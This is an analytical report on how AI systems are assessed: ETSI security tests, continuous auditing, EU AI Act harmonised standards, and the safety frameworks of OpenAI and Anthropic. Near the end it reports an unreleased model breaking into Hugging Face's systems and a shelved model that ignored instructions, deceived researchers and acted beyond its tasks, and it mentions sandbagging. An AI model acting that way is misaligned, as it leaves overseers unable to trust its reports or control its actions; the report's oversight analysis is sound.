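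This makes little difference for the hashes, because any sensible method involves comparing the same strings, but it could decide the outcome for 5.1.2-2. An assessor who spends a day running the test cases in the company's own threat model may find that every control works, while one who hires specialists for two weeks may discover the thirty small payments. Both have followed the standard, but a client who sees only "conforms to EN 304 223" can't tell which assessment took place.

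An assessor may also wrongly treat a criterion from the guide as a requirement. Under 5.2.3-4, operators must tell end-users about a model update before it happens. The guide recommends at least a month's notice. An operator that gives one day's notice has treated its users badly but has met the requirement, so an assessor would be wrong to fail it for giving less than a month's notice.

Keeping the assessment method separate from the requirements, as ISO/IEC 17007 recommends, lets clients choose how thorough an assessment they want. But comparable results require a common method and some way to make assessors use it. ETSI already has a common method for internet-connected consumer devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, a separate specification, TS 103 701, sets out how to assess these devices against ETSI's security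 requirements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security says the specification makes test results comparable, and testing under it can help a manufacturer get the country's IT security label.

A label scheme or a contract could do the same for AI by naming TS 104 216. Until then, a client can name its own method. The banks could require the fraud-detection company's system to be tested against a stated list of attacks, repeated a stated number of times, with a limit on losses. A pass would then have a definite meaning under the contract and also serve as evidence for 5.1.2-2.

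### From one-off audits to continuous assessment

The verdicts so far apply only to version 3.2. If the company retrains its model every week to keep up with new kinds of fraud, version 3.3 will replace it within days, and a yearly audit will examine one version in 52. EN 304 223 only recommends that developers treat major updates as new versions and test them again (5.4.1-2). A tester could argue that every update is a release and therefore needs testing under 5.2.5-1, but a developer could reply that 5.4.1-2 would then be unnecessary.

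TS 104 008, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), offers a method for systems like this, called CABCA. It comes from a different ETSI committee and is not specific to EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) argued when announcing the specification that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. CABCA replaces these audits with automated checks that continue for as long as the system is in use.

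The process has four main parts:

1. Scoping. The company identifies the laws, standards or other documents that the system has to meet. The fraud-detection company could choose EN 304 223.
2. Operationalisation. The company identifies the relevant qualities and risks, derives measurable requirements and metrics from them, and sets up the measurements. It records these choices in an operationalisation specification.
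3. Continuous assessment. Automated tools gather evidence during development, training and operation, store the results and update the system's conformity status.
4. Documentation. The records link the original requirements to the measurements and the results, so that others can trace how the company reached a given status.

There are separate paths for self-assessment, third-party assessment, and certification. ETSI also provides two worked examples. One covers testing whether a support-ticket assistant leaks personal data, and the other covers monitoring for changes in the data behind a demand-forecasting system.

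For the fraud-detection company, the operationalisation of the three provisions might look like this:

| Provision | What the tools check | When | What changes the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2: hashes | Whether each file sent to clients matches its published hash | At each release, then daily | A missing or different hash |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations | Whether a dated test record exists for the base model in use | Whenever the base model changes | A base model in use without a record |
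| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks | How many of 300 agreed attacks succeed against a test copy | After each weekly retraining | More than six successes |

Continuous assessment lets the company give the status of the version that clients are using today, rather than only say, after a yearly audit, that version 3.2 met certain requirements in March. If a bank loses money to fraud in August, the company can look up which version was running and how that version did in its last test. If retraining accidentally weakens a defence, that should also show up within a week instead of at the next audit.

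Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes TS 104 008 as the first specification that lets companies track regulatory requirements for AI continuously and automatically. The institute helped write the specification, so its description is not neutral. Parts of EN 304 223 will be hard to automate. For example, a tool can confirm that a threat model exists and was recently updated, but it can't easily assess the model's quality.

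Continuous assessment also doesn't settle what "withstand" means. Somebody still has to choose the 300 attacks and the limit of six, and under self-assessment, the company chooses them. But the choice is now in a document that a client or an outside assessor can ask to see. The attacks also need regular replacement, because a company that retrains every week against the same 300 will gradually learn to stop those and perhaps no others.

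Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a model that meets the limit has a 5% chance of failing each weekly test by chance, and the results are independent, it has about a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. The company therefore needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a failure, such as by repeating the test once with a larger sample before changing the status.

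## How European law attaches legal effect to some standards and not others

EN 304 223 and EN 18286 are both voluntary European Standards on AI. But the European Commission has cited EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal in support of the AI Act. This gives a company that meets EN 18286 a "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that it meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. The fraud-detection company gets no such benefit from EN 304 223, however well its system does in the tests.

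### From the law to the CE marking

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to AI in products such as medical devices. The Act places most of these duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Take a vendor that sells employers a tool for ranking CVs. Once it has established that the tool is high-risk, it goes through these steps:

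1. It identifies the legal requirements. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the vendor to run a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.
2. It decides how to meet them. It can use harmonised standards, if they exist, or find its own methods and justify them.
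3. It carries out a conformity assessment. For a CV-ranking tool, the vendor does this itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the statement that the tool meets the Act. It keeps the declaration for ten years in case an authority wants to see it.
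5. It adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

The CE marking on this tool therefore rests on a first-party check, although a buyer may assume that an independent laboratory tested it.

Other systems need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Many medical devices already need one, and its assessment then covers the AI requirements too. For some biometric systems, such as face recognition, the standards also affect who does the assessment. A vendor that has fully applied harmonised standards for the system requirements can choose to assess itself. If the standards don't exist yet, or the vendor applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.

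### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 does not set a figure for the "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it requires the vendor to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. An employer will therefore see a number, but the vendor can choose one that makes the tool look good.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them are qualified. The tool shortlists 60 people, of whom 30 are qualified. It has correctly shortlisted 30 people and correctly rejected 920, so the vendor can declare an accuracy of 95%. A tool that rejected everybody would have the same accuracy. But the tool found only 30 of the 50 qualified applicants, or 60%.

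Robustness is no easier. If the tool ranks an applicant 200 places lower because her CV has two columns instead of one, most people would call that a fault. If she drops three places, they might not, and the Act doesn't give a limit. Other articles use similar words:

| Subject | Article | What a standard would have to make specific |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | When the remaining risk is "acceptable" |
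| Data and bias | 10 | When data is "sufficiently representative", and how to look for bias |
| Logging | 12 | Which events are "relevant" enough to record |
| Transparency | 13 | When a system is "sufficiently transparent" for its users |
| Human oversight | 14 | When people can "effectively" oversee a system |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Which metrics to use, and what level is "appropriate" |
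| Cybersecurity | 15 | Which attacks a system has to resist, and how well |

The legislators left these gaps on purpose. Since 1985 the EU has limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

### How a standard acquires legal effect

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission requests it, a European standards body adopts it, and the Commission reviews it and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. For high-risk AI, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies, in 2023 and amended it in 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.

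The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist it agreed with the two bodies. A standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance "in an objectively verifiable manner". OWASP set itself a similar rule for the AISVS, but its draft still included a screen for prompt injection with no detection rate. The checklist will help testers only if the Commission rejects standards that fail it.

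Manufacturers that rely on cited standards are presumed to comply with the law, but an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence that the system doesn't meet the requirement. The European Commission's description of these manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore a little too strong. The Act also lets authorities act against a compliant system that turns out to endanger people. The presumption still helps the manufacturer, which would otherwise have to explain why its own method was good enough.

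### EN 18286 and what its presumption covers

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it legal effect on 14 October. A vendor whose procedures already met the standard in August therefore had no presumption of conformity until mid-October, when it gained one without changing those procedures.

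CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies to providers of AI systems in any sector and contains both requirements and guidance. The presumption of conformity doesn't cover all of it. A harmonised standard normally has an Annex ZA, with a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. A company that complies with the normative clauses in the table gets the presumption only for the matching provisions. The annex is informative. The Commission's citation of the standard creates the legal effect, and the table shows its scope. For EN 18286, the matching provision is Article 17, on quality management.

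It is not settled whether a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its request for the standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". Article 17 falls outside that range because it regulates the provider and not the system. The Commission has nevertheless treated it as something a standard can cover. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give the presumption for Article 17, and rejected that standard because its concept of risk and its objective are different. A vendor can probably rely on the citation of EN 18286, but only a court could settle the question.

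The standard is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly avoid requirements for the company, since Article 17 consists of 13 elements that the company's quality system must include, such as testing procedures and their frequency, data management, incident reporting, and a division of responsibilities among staff.

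An assessor can check all of these without learning whether the CV-ranking tool works. Suppose the vendor's procedure requires a test every three months on 2,000 past applications, with a report to the head of product. The assessor finds four reports from the past year, all on time and signed. In the latest test, the tool missed 40% of qualified applicants and missed women more often than men. A good quality system would make the vendor investigate and decide what to do, and the assessor can look for that decision. But Article 17 sets no limit on missed applicants or on the gap between men and women, so the assessor can't use it to fail the tool for either.

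CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice about the work of the consumer organisation ANEC, accurately describes the standard as translating the law into "practical processes which can be verified". The notice also promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI", which the standard provides only indirectly. A company that tests regularly is more likely to discover that its tool is unfair, but an applicant cannot tell whether it is unfair without seeing the results.

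### Documents that give no presumption

CEN-CENELEC's TR 18347 is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements from which an authority could presume conformity. A vendor could still cite it when explaining a design decision, as it could cite the NIST Playbook.

The documents' legal status is easy to confuse, because a supplier could truthfully describe most of them as "European standards work on AI".

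| Document | What it is | What conformity gives a provider under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Harmonised standard, cited on 14 October 2026 | Presumption for quality management |
| prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 | Draft standards on risk management and logging | No presumption unless the Commission cites the final versions |
| EN 304 223 | European Standard on AI security, written outside the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC | No presumption, though the test results may serve as evidence |
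| TR 18347 | Technical Report | Nothing to conform to |

### The missing standards and the new deadlines

In October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published standard, EN 18286. The standards that would make the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 specific were all unfinished. They cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, bias, data and cybersecurity.

Late standards are one reason some of the AI Act's duties have been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amends the Act and attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" partly to late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. It postpones duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August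 2027 to 2 August 2028.

This may not be enough time. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the standard on accuracy by early September 2027 for the Commission to cite it before the December deadline. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool would then have almost no time to redesign its tests around the standard. A sensible vendor will start from the drafts and accept that it may have to redo some of the work.

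The drafts may also change a good deal. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against the checklist. The European Commission reports that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. If the final versions are late or poor, the Commission can publish guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity, or write "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, which do. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards did not cover the legal requirements.

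### Whether the drafts can set criteria

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has to address Article 9, which requires that the remaining risk be judged "acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes that judgment. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, but it doesn't set values for those thresholds.

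A standard could fill this gap with a number or with a procedure for choosing one. As with credential rotation, a single number is unlikely to suit every system, since the standard applies to exam marking, credit scoring and border control, so the realistic choice is between a loose procedure and a strict one. Under a loose procedure, the vendor "shall define criteria for acceptable risk" and would pass with almost any. Under a strict one, the vendor would also have to name the people an error could harm, estimate how badly and how often, record who approved the limit, and give reasons.

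A tester could do much more with the strict version. If the vendor accepted a 40% rate of missed applicants because a lower rate would have delayed the launch, the tester could report that this reason has nothing to do with harm to applicants. EN 304 223, by contrast, allows operators to choose controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance". The difference matters because the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which usually fall on people outside the vendor's company.

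Logging is easier to specify. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A tester can run one search and look for each item in the log. For the CV-ranking tool, however, Article 12 only requires the system to log events "relevant" to purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system.

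The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, should specify which events to record. For the CV-ranking tool, a useful minimum would be the time, the model version, the CV, the rank it received, and any change a recruiter made. A tester could then submit a CV and check for these five entries. If the standard instead let each provider decide which events are relevant, a vendor could omit recruiters' changes and still pass. Nobody could later find out whether recruiters ever overruled the tool, which is some of the best evidence on human oversight.

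The Commission's criterion that wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices is harder to apply to risk management than to logging. A horizontal standard can reasonably let providers choose a risk limit, provided it constrains their reasons for the choice, but letting them choose what to log is much less justifiable.

### Who should make the value judgements

Harmonised standards have long been used for product safety, but the AI Act also uses them to protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked whether it was risky to entrust this protection to private organisations. The European Commission (2025) replied in January 2025 that fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". It pointed to its request to the standards bodies, which contains strong references to inclusive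 drafting and fundamental rights expertise.

The CV-ranking tool shows why expertise may not settle the matter. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 applicants are men, of whom 30 are qualified, and 500 are women, of whom 20 are qualified. A perfect tool would shortlist exactly those 50 people. It would select 6% of the men and 4% of the women, and under New York's calculation the women's impact ratio would be 0.67. A tool that shortlisted 25 men and 25 women would have a ratio of 1.00, but it would have to leave out five qualified men and include five women who weren't qualified. (The label "qualified" may itself reflect past discrimination, for example if it depends on unbroken years of employment.)

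A statistician can calculate both results but can't say which tool is fairer. If the standard on bias requires equal selection rates, a committee of experts will have made a political choice. If it lets providers pick their own measure of fairness, they make that choice themselves, with a commercial interest in the answer. For critics of delegation, who usually focus on the committee, a vague standard can be worse because providers choose without any outside comment.

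The European Commission reviews each standard before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard doesn't fully cover the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. These checks work best when a standard contradicts the law, but a standard that requires equal selection rates may be as compatible with the word "bias" as one that doesn't. The Commission also accepts that it has no power over the technical content of a standard that is consistent with the law and followed the right procedure.

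### Closed drafting

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the secrecy of the work. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission said it didn't hold them.

The drafting bodies' rules keep most of this information inside the committee. Working documents should not leave the organisations involved, and participants may not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. On the internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. An outsider who reads a lenient clause on accuracy therefore can't find out whether the person who proposed it works for a company that sells such tools.

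In its complaint, the group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire from March 2025, more than half of the experts were from civil society organisations, public authorities and academia, or were independents. This is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official statistics, "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. Joining a committee is also easier than influencing it. The Commission concedes that consumer, environmental, labour and small-business groups struggle with the length and cost of the process, even though the EU funds them. Its proposals to reform standardisation, which EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported in October, aim to make the process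 faster and involve more small companies.

Still, these groups have more than a token role. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Commission reads this narrowly. A draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so in the Commission's view neither the draft nor the minutes form part of EU law. The Commission also argues that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. For EN 18286, the text for comment was CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), dated October, which the Slovenian standards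 body SIST (2026) issued as a draft national standard in January.

The public enquiry partly addresses the complaint by letting outsiders read the committee's proposal and object to it. But they still can't see which options the committee rejected or why, and by then the experts may have spent years reaching a compromise they don't want to reopen.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied either. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and subjects their work to "meaningful substantive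 review". But she also made suggestions for more openness, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her finding on review deserves some caution because, by the date of the decision, the Commission had cited only the standard on quality management, which leaves most of the hard questions about accuracy and bias to other documents. The review of the standard on bias will be a much better test of her finding.

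### Paid access

Standards bodies sell their documents, including those with legal effect. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a PDF for download "after purchase". The price is trivial for a large vendor, but more of an obstacle for a job applicant who wants to know what the vendor had to do, or for a small company that has to buy a whole set of standards to find out which ones it needs.

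The Commission's own argument about legal effect helps these readers. If a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law when it is cited, then EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, so the applicant can request a copy from it. Requesting a copy is still an odd way to get to read the law, and it doesn't help anyone who wants to comment on a standard before it is final.

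### The case for shared technical terms

The European Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialists. It also notes that companies are the main users of the standards and want legal certainty. A better argument for standards concerns the people who check the companies.

National authorities across the EU will enforce the AI Act, and various notified bodies will carry out assessments under it. Without common terms, one authority could record the CV-ranking tool's accuracy as 95% and another as 60% from the same 1,000 applications, and each would be correct by its own definition. The vendor could then show its customers the better result, and neither authority could easily use the other's file.

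A standard could prevent this without deciding how accurate a tool has to be. It could require vendors to report the share of qualified applicants that the tool finds and the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, both measured on a random sample of recent applications. It could also specify which records the vendor has to keep and who decides which applicants are qualified. An assessor in Lisbon could then repeat a test done in Helsinki and get a comparable result. Legislators or a sector regulator could set the minimum accuracy. If neither does, the vendor could set it and publish its reasons.

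This division of labour would take many of the value judgements away from the committee, but the committee would still choose what to measure, and that choice affects who benefits. If the standard required only overall figures, a vendor could meet it and never find out that its tool misses qualified women more often than qualified men. ANEC or an equality body could ask for a breakdown by sex, but only if it sees the draft while the committee is still willing to change it.

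## Frontier models: requirements and tests written by the developer

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do most of the work of writing, reviewing and applying their own requirements. For a harmonised standard, a committee drafts the text, the Commission reviews it, and vendors apply it. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework in which the company chooses which dangers to look for, how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply, and how to test for that capability. The company also judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

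When a developer writes its own requirements, guidance and evaluation procedures, the difference between them loses much of its practical value. Suppose a company writes, "We will not release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards." The company also writes the tests for "dangerous" and the guidance on what counts as "adequate", and its own executives read the results. If a result is awkward, they can decide that the test was flawed, that the guidance wasn't binding, or that the requirement is out of date. Any of these may be true, but an outsider usually can't tell.

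### OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold.

In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach High is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (Planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal also counts.)

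OpenAI requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. For a Critical model, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. An appendix offers advice through example safeguards, which OpenAI says not to treat as a definitive checklist.

OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that the company picks beforehand. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. It then bases its recommendation on both the scores and "holistic judgment". The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

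That leaves two acceptance criteria, and both are vague. It is unclear whether a model that breaks into 12 of 40 well-protected systems has broken into "many". OpenAI also plans to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the main text of the framework gives no figures. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

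The post is right about the safeguards, but the capability thresholds have had some effect. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had encrypted the model's files, begun monitoring all its internal use of tools, and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards.

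It is harder to establish whether OpenAI met its own "halt" clause. An outsider would need to know when Astra first crossed the threshold, when OpenAI specified the safeguards, and whether development stopped in between. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the threshold, and that the company was rewriting the framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its announcement of 1 September still linked to the 2025 revision. This broke no requirement, because OpenAI had stated an expectation and had not committed to the update.

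### Anthropic's policy on biological weapons

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The first version, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

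For biological weapons, the 2025 versions set the threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use one. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, although it had not established that it had. It treated an inconclusive result as a failure, much as NIST's assessors do when they return "other than satisfied". This is a good rule that few of the standards covered so far include.

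Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has a quite different structure: recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports, with notes on the old levels in an appendix. For biological weapons, it offers guidance through the industry recommendations and requires Anthropic to publish risk reports. The sections on the reports' contents and on external review set out the procedure, including how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. The acceptance criterion is mostly Anthropic's judgement of how much risk remains.

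| Kind of text | OpenAI on cyberattacks | Anthropic on biological weapons | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Sufficient safeguards before release and, for Critical models, during development | Publish risk reports | Whether a report came out, but not whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Advice | Example safeguards | Recommendations for the industry | Nothing |
| Evaluation procedure | Automated tests, then deeper tests if the advisory group wants them | Reports with set contents, and external review | Only as much as the company publishes |
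| Acceptance criterion | A description of dangerous capabilities, and "sufficiently minimize" | A judgement of the remaining risk | Very little without the company's own data |

An outsider can therefore verify Anthropic's requirement more easily than OpenAI's, because it is easier to check whether and when a company published a report than whether its model is safe enough. But people want the model to be safe enough, and publishing a report does not guarantee that. The report does at least give critics an argument to challenge.

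### What outsiders get to see

Developers sometimes publish few details about their tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), pointed out that the GPT-6 Astra card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test for invented answers, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

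Outside testers with access to the model can do much better. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the model's potential for biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October and found that an early variant, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before release. The fault meant that one layer of protection was missing, but users were probably never exposed to it, because the variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout.

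SecureBio could do this because OpenAI gave it access. Under the framework, OpenAI works with third parties "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside organisations would begin assessments on the company's premises, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This is an improvement on a few days of remote access, though OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

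### Fast revisions and loose ones

The best argument for letting developers write their own requirements is that they can revise them quickly. Most of the AI Act's standards are still unfinished after three years, while Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months. Anthropic also publishes its earlier versions and marked-up copies showing the changes. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a research category for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

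A company can loosen a requirement just as quickly. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. Under the first version, a model would have reached the Critical threshold if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with the problem through its usage rules. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a societal response "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

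On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion threshold from its framework. Until then, a sufficiently persuasive model would have triggered the company's strictest safeguards. The revision therefore changed what testers could report about the same model.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. An outsider could check the announcement, but the minimum level of protection would depend on the rival's safeguards.

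Anthropic's promise to pause also became weaker. Since version 3.0 of the policy, the company's response depends partly on what other developers do, and the policy has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". Customers and regulators can place little reliance on a requirement that its author can drop once it becomes too hard to keep. There is still a serious argument for the change, because a pause by one careful company may let a careless one take the lead.

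New kinds of attack appear every month, so a company should be free to add tests and dangers to its framework immediately. Removing a danger or weakening a safeguard is rarely as urgent, so the framework could require an outside review and a delay of, say, 90 days before such a change takes effect.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security has ten commitments, divided into measures.

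The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The last overlaps with a subject that OpenAI had dropped from its own framework three months earlier. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a second document, which explains how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law and covers harmful manipulation. The code therefore brought back much of the subject that OpenAI had removed.

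The code doesn't set a limit for any of the four. Signatories define their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, justify them, and agree not to go ahead if a model doesn't meet them. Suppose two companies test whether their models help novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. One could set its limit at 5% of novices and the other at 20%, and both could comply if they adequately justified their limits.

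This still requires more of a company than rules it writes only for itself. A tester can ask whether the criteria exist and are measurable, and whether the company applied them before release. According to the European Commission's report on responsibility for risk, the code also requires companies to give the people in charge of risk staff, money, information and computing power. If the person in charge of biological risk has no budget for tests, the company would struggle to argue that it met this commitment.

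A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, although signing doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A company that hasn't signed has to show compliance another way.

### The Commission as tester

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a provider. If they aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider can't refuse access, which may include the source code as well as the interface that customers use. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

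For the first time, a developer of frontier models in Europe can face a tester it didn't invite. The Commission could choose its own attack prompts and run them on the version that customers use. If a company reported that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and the Commission measured 80%, the company would be expected to explain the difference.

However, the Commission has no acceptance criterion of its own. If it also measured 99%, it would have to decide whether that is enough, and the provider would answer that its own criterion was 98%. The Commission could argue that this criterion doesn't satisfy the Act, but the legal dispute would be about an undefined level of risk and could take years.

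### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

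Under SB 53, if a company writes in its framework, "We will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release," that requirement becomes enforceable, even though the company chose it rather than legislators. A tester can check the dates of the tests against the release date. The company can change the requirement, including by loosening it, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons.

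The law may also discourage companies from making precise commitments. A company that promises to run at least 500 attack prompts per model breaks the law if it runs 400, but it would be fairly safe with either number if it had promised only "appropriate testing". Lawyers will probably prefer the vaguer wording, which gives testers much less to check.

It is also unclear which text SB 53 makes enforceable, and no court has settled the question. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for its legal obligations, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. If only the newer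 *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as the published framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework, such as the "halt" clause, without violating the duty to follow its published framework. A separate ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply.

### A model that missed the bar

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

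This is good evidence that a requirement written by the developer can stop a release. OpenAI gave up an important product while its competitors were releasing models every few weeks, and no regulator had ordered it to.

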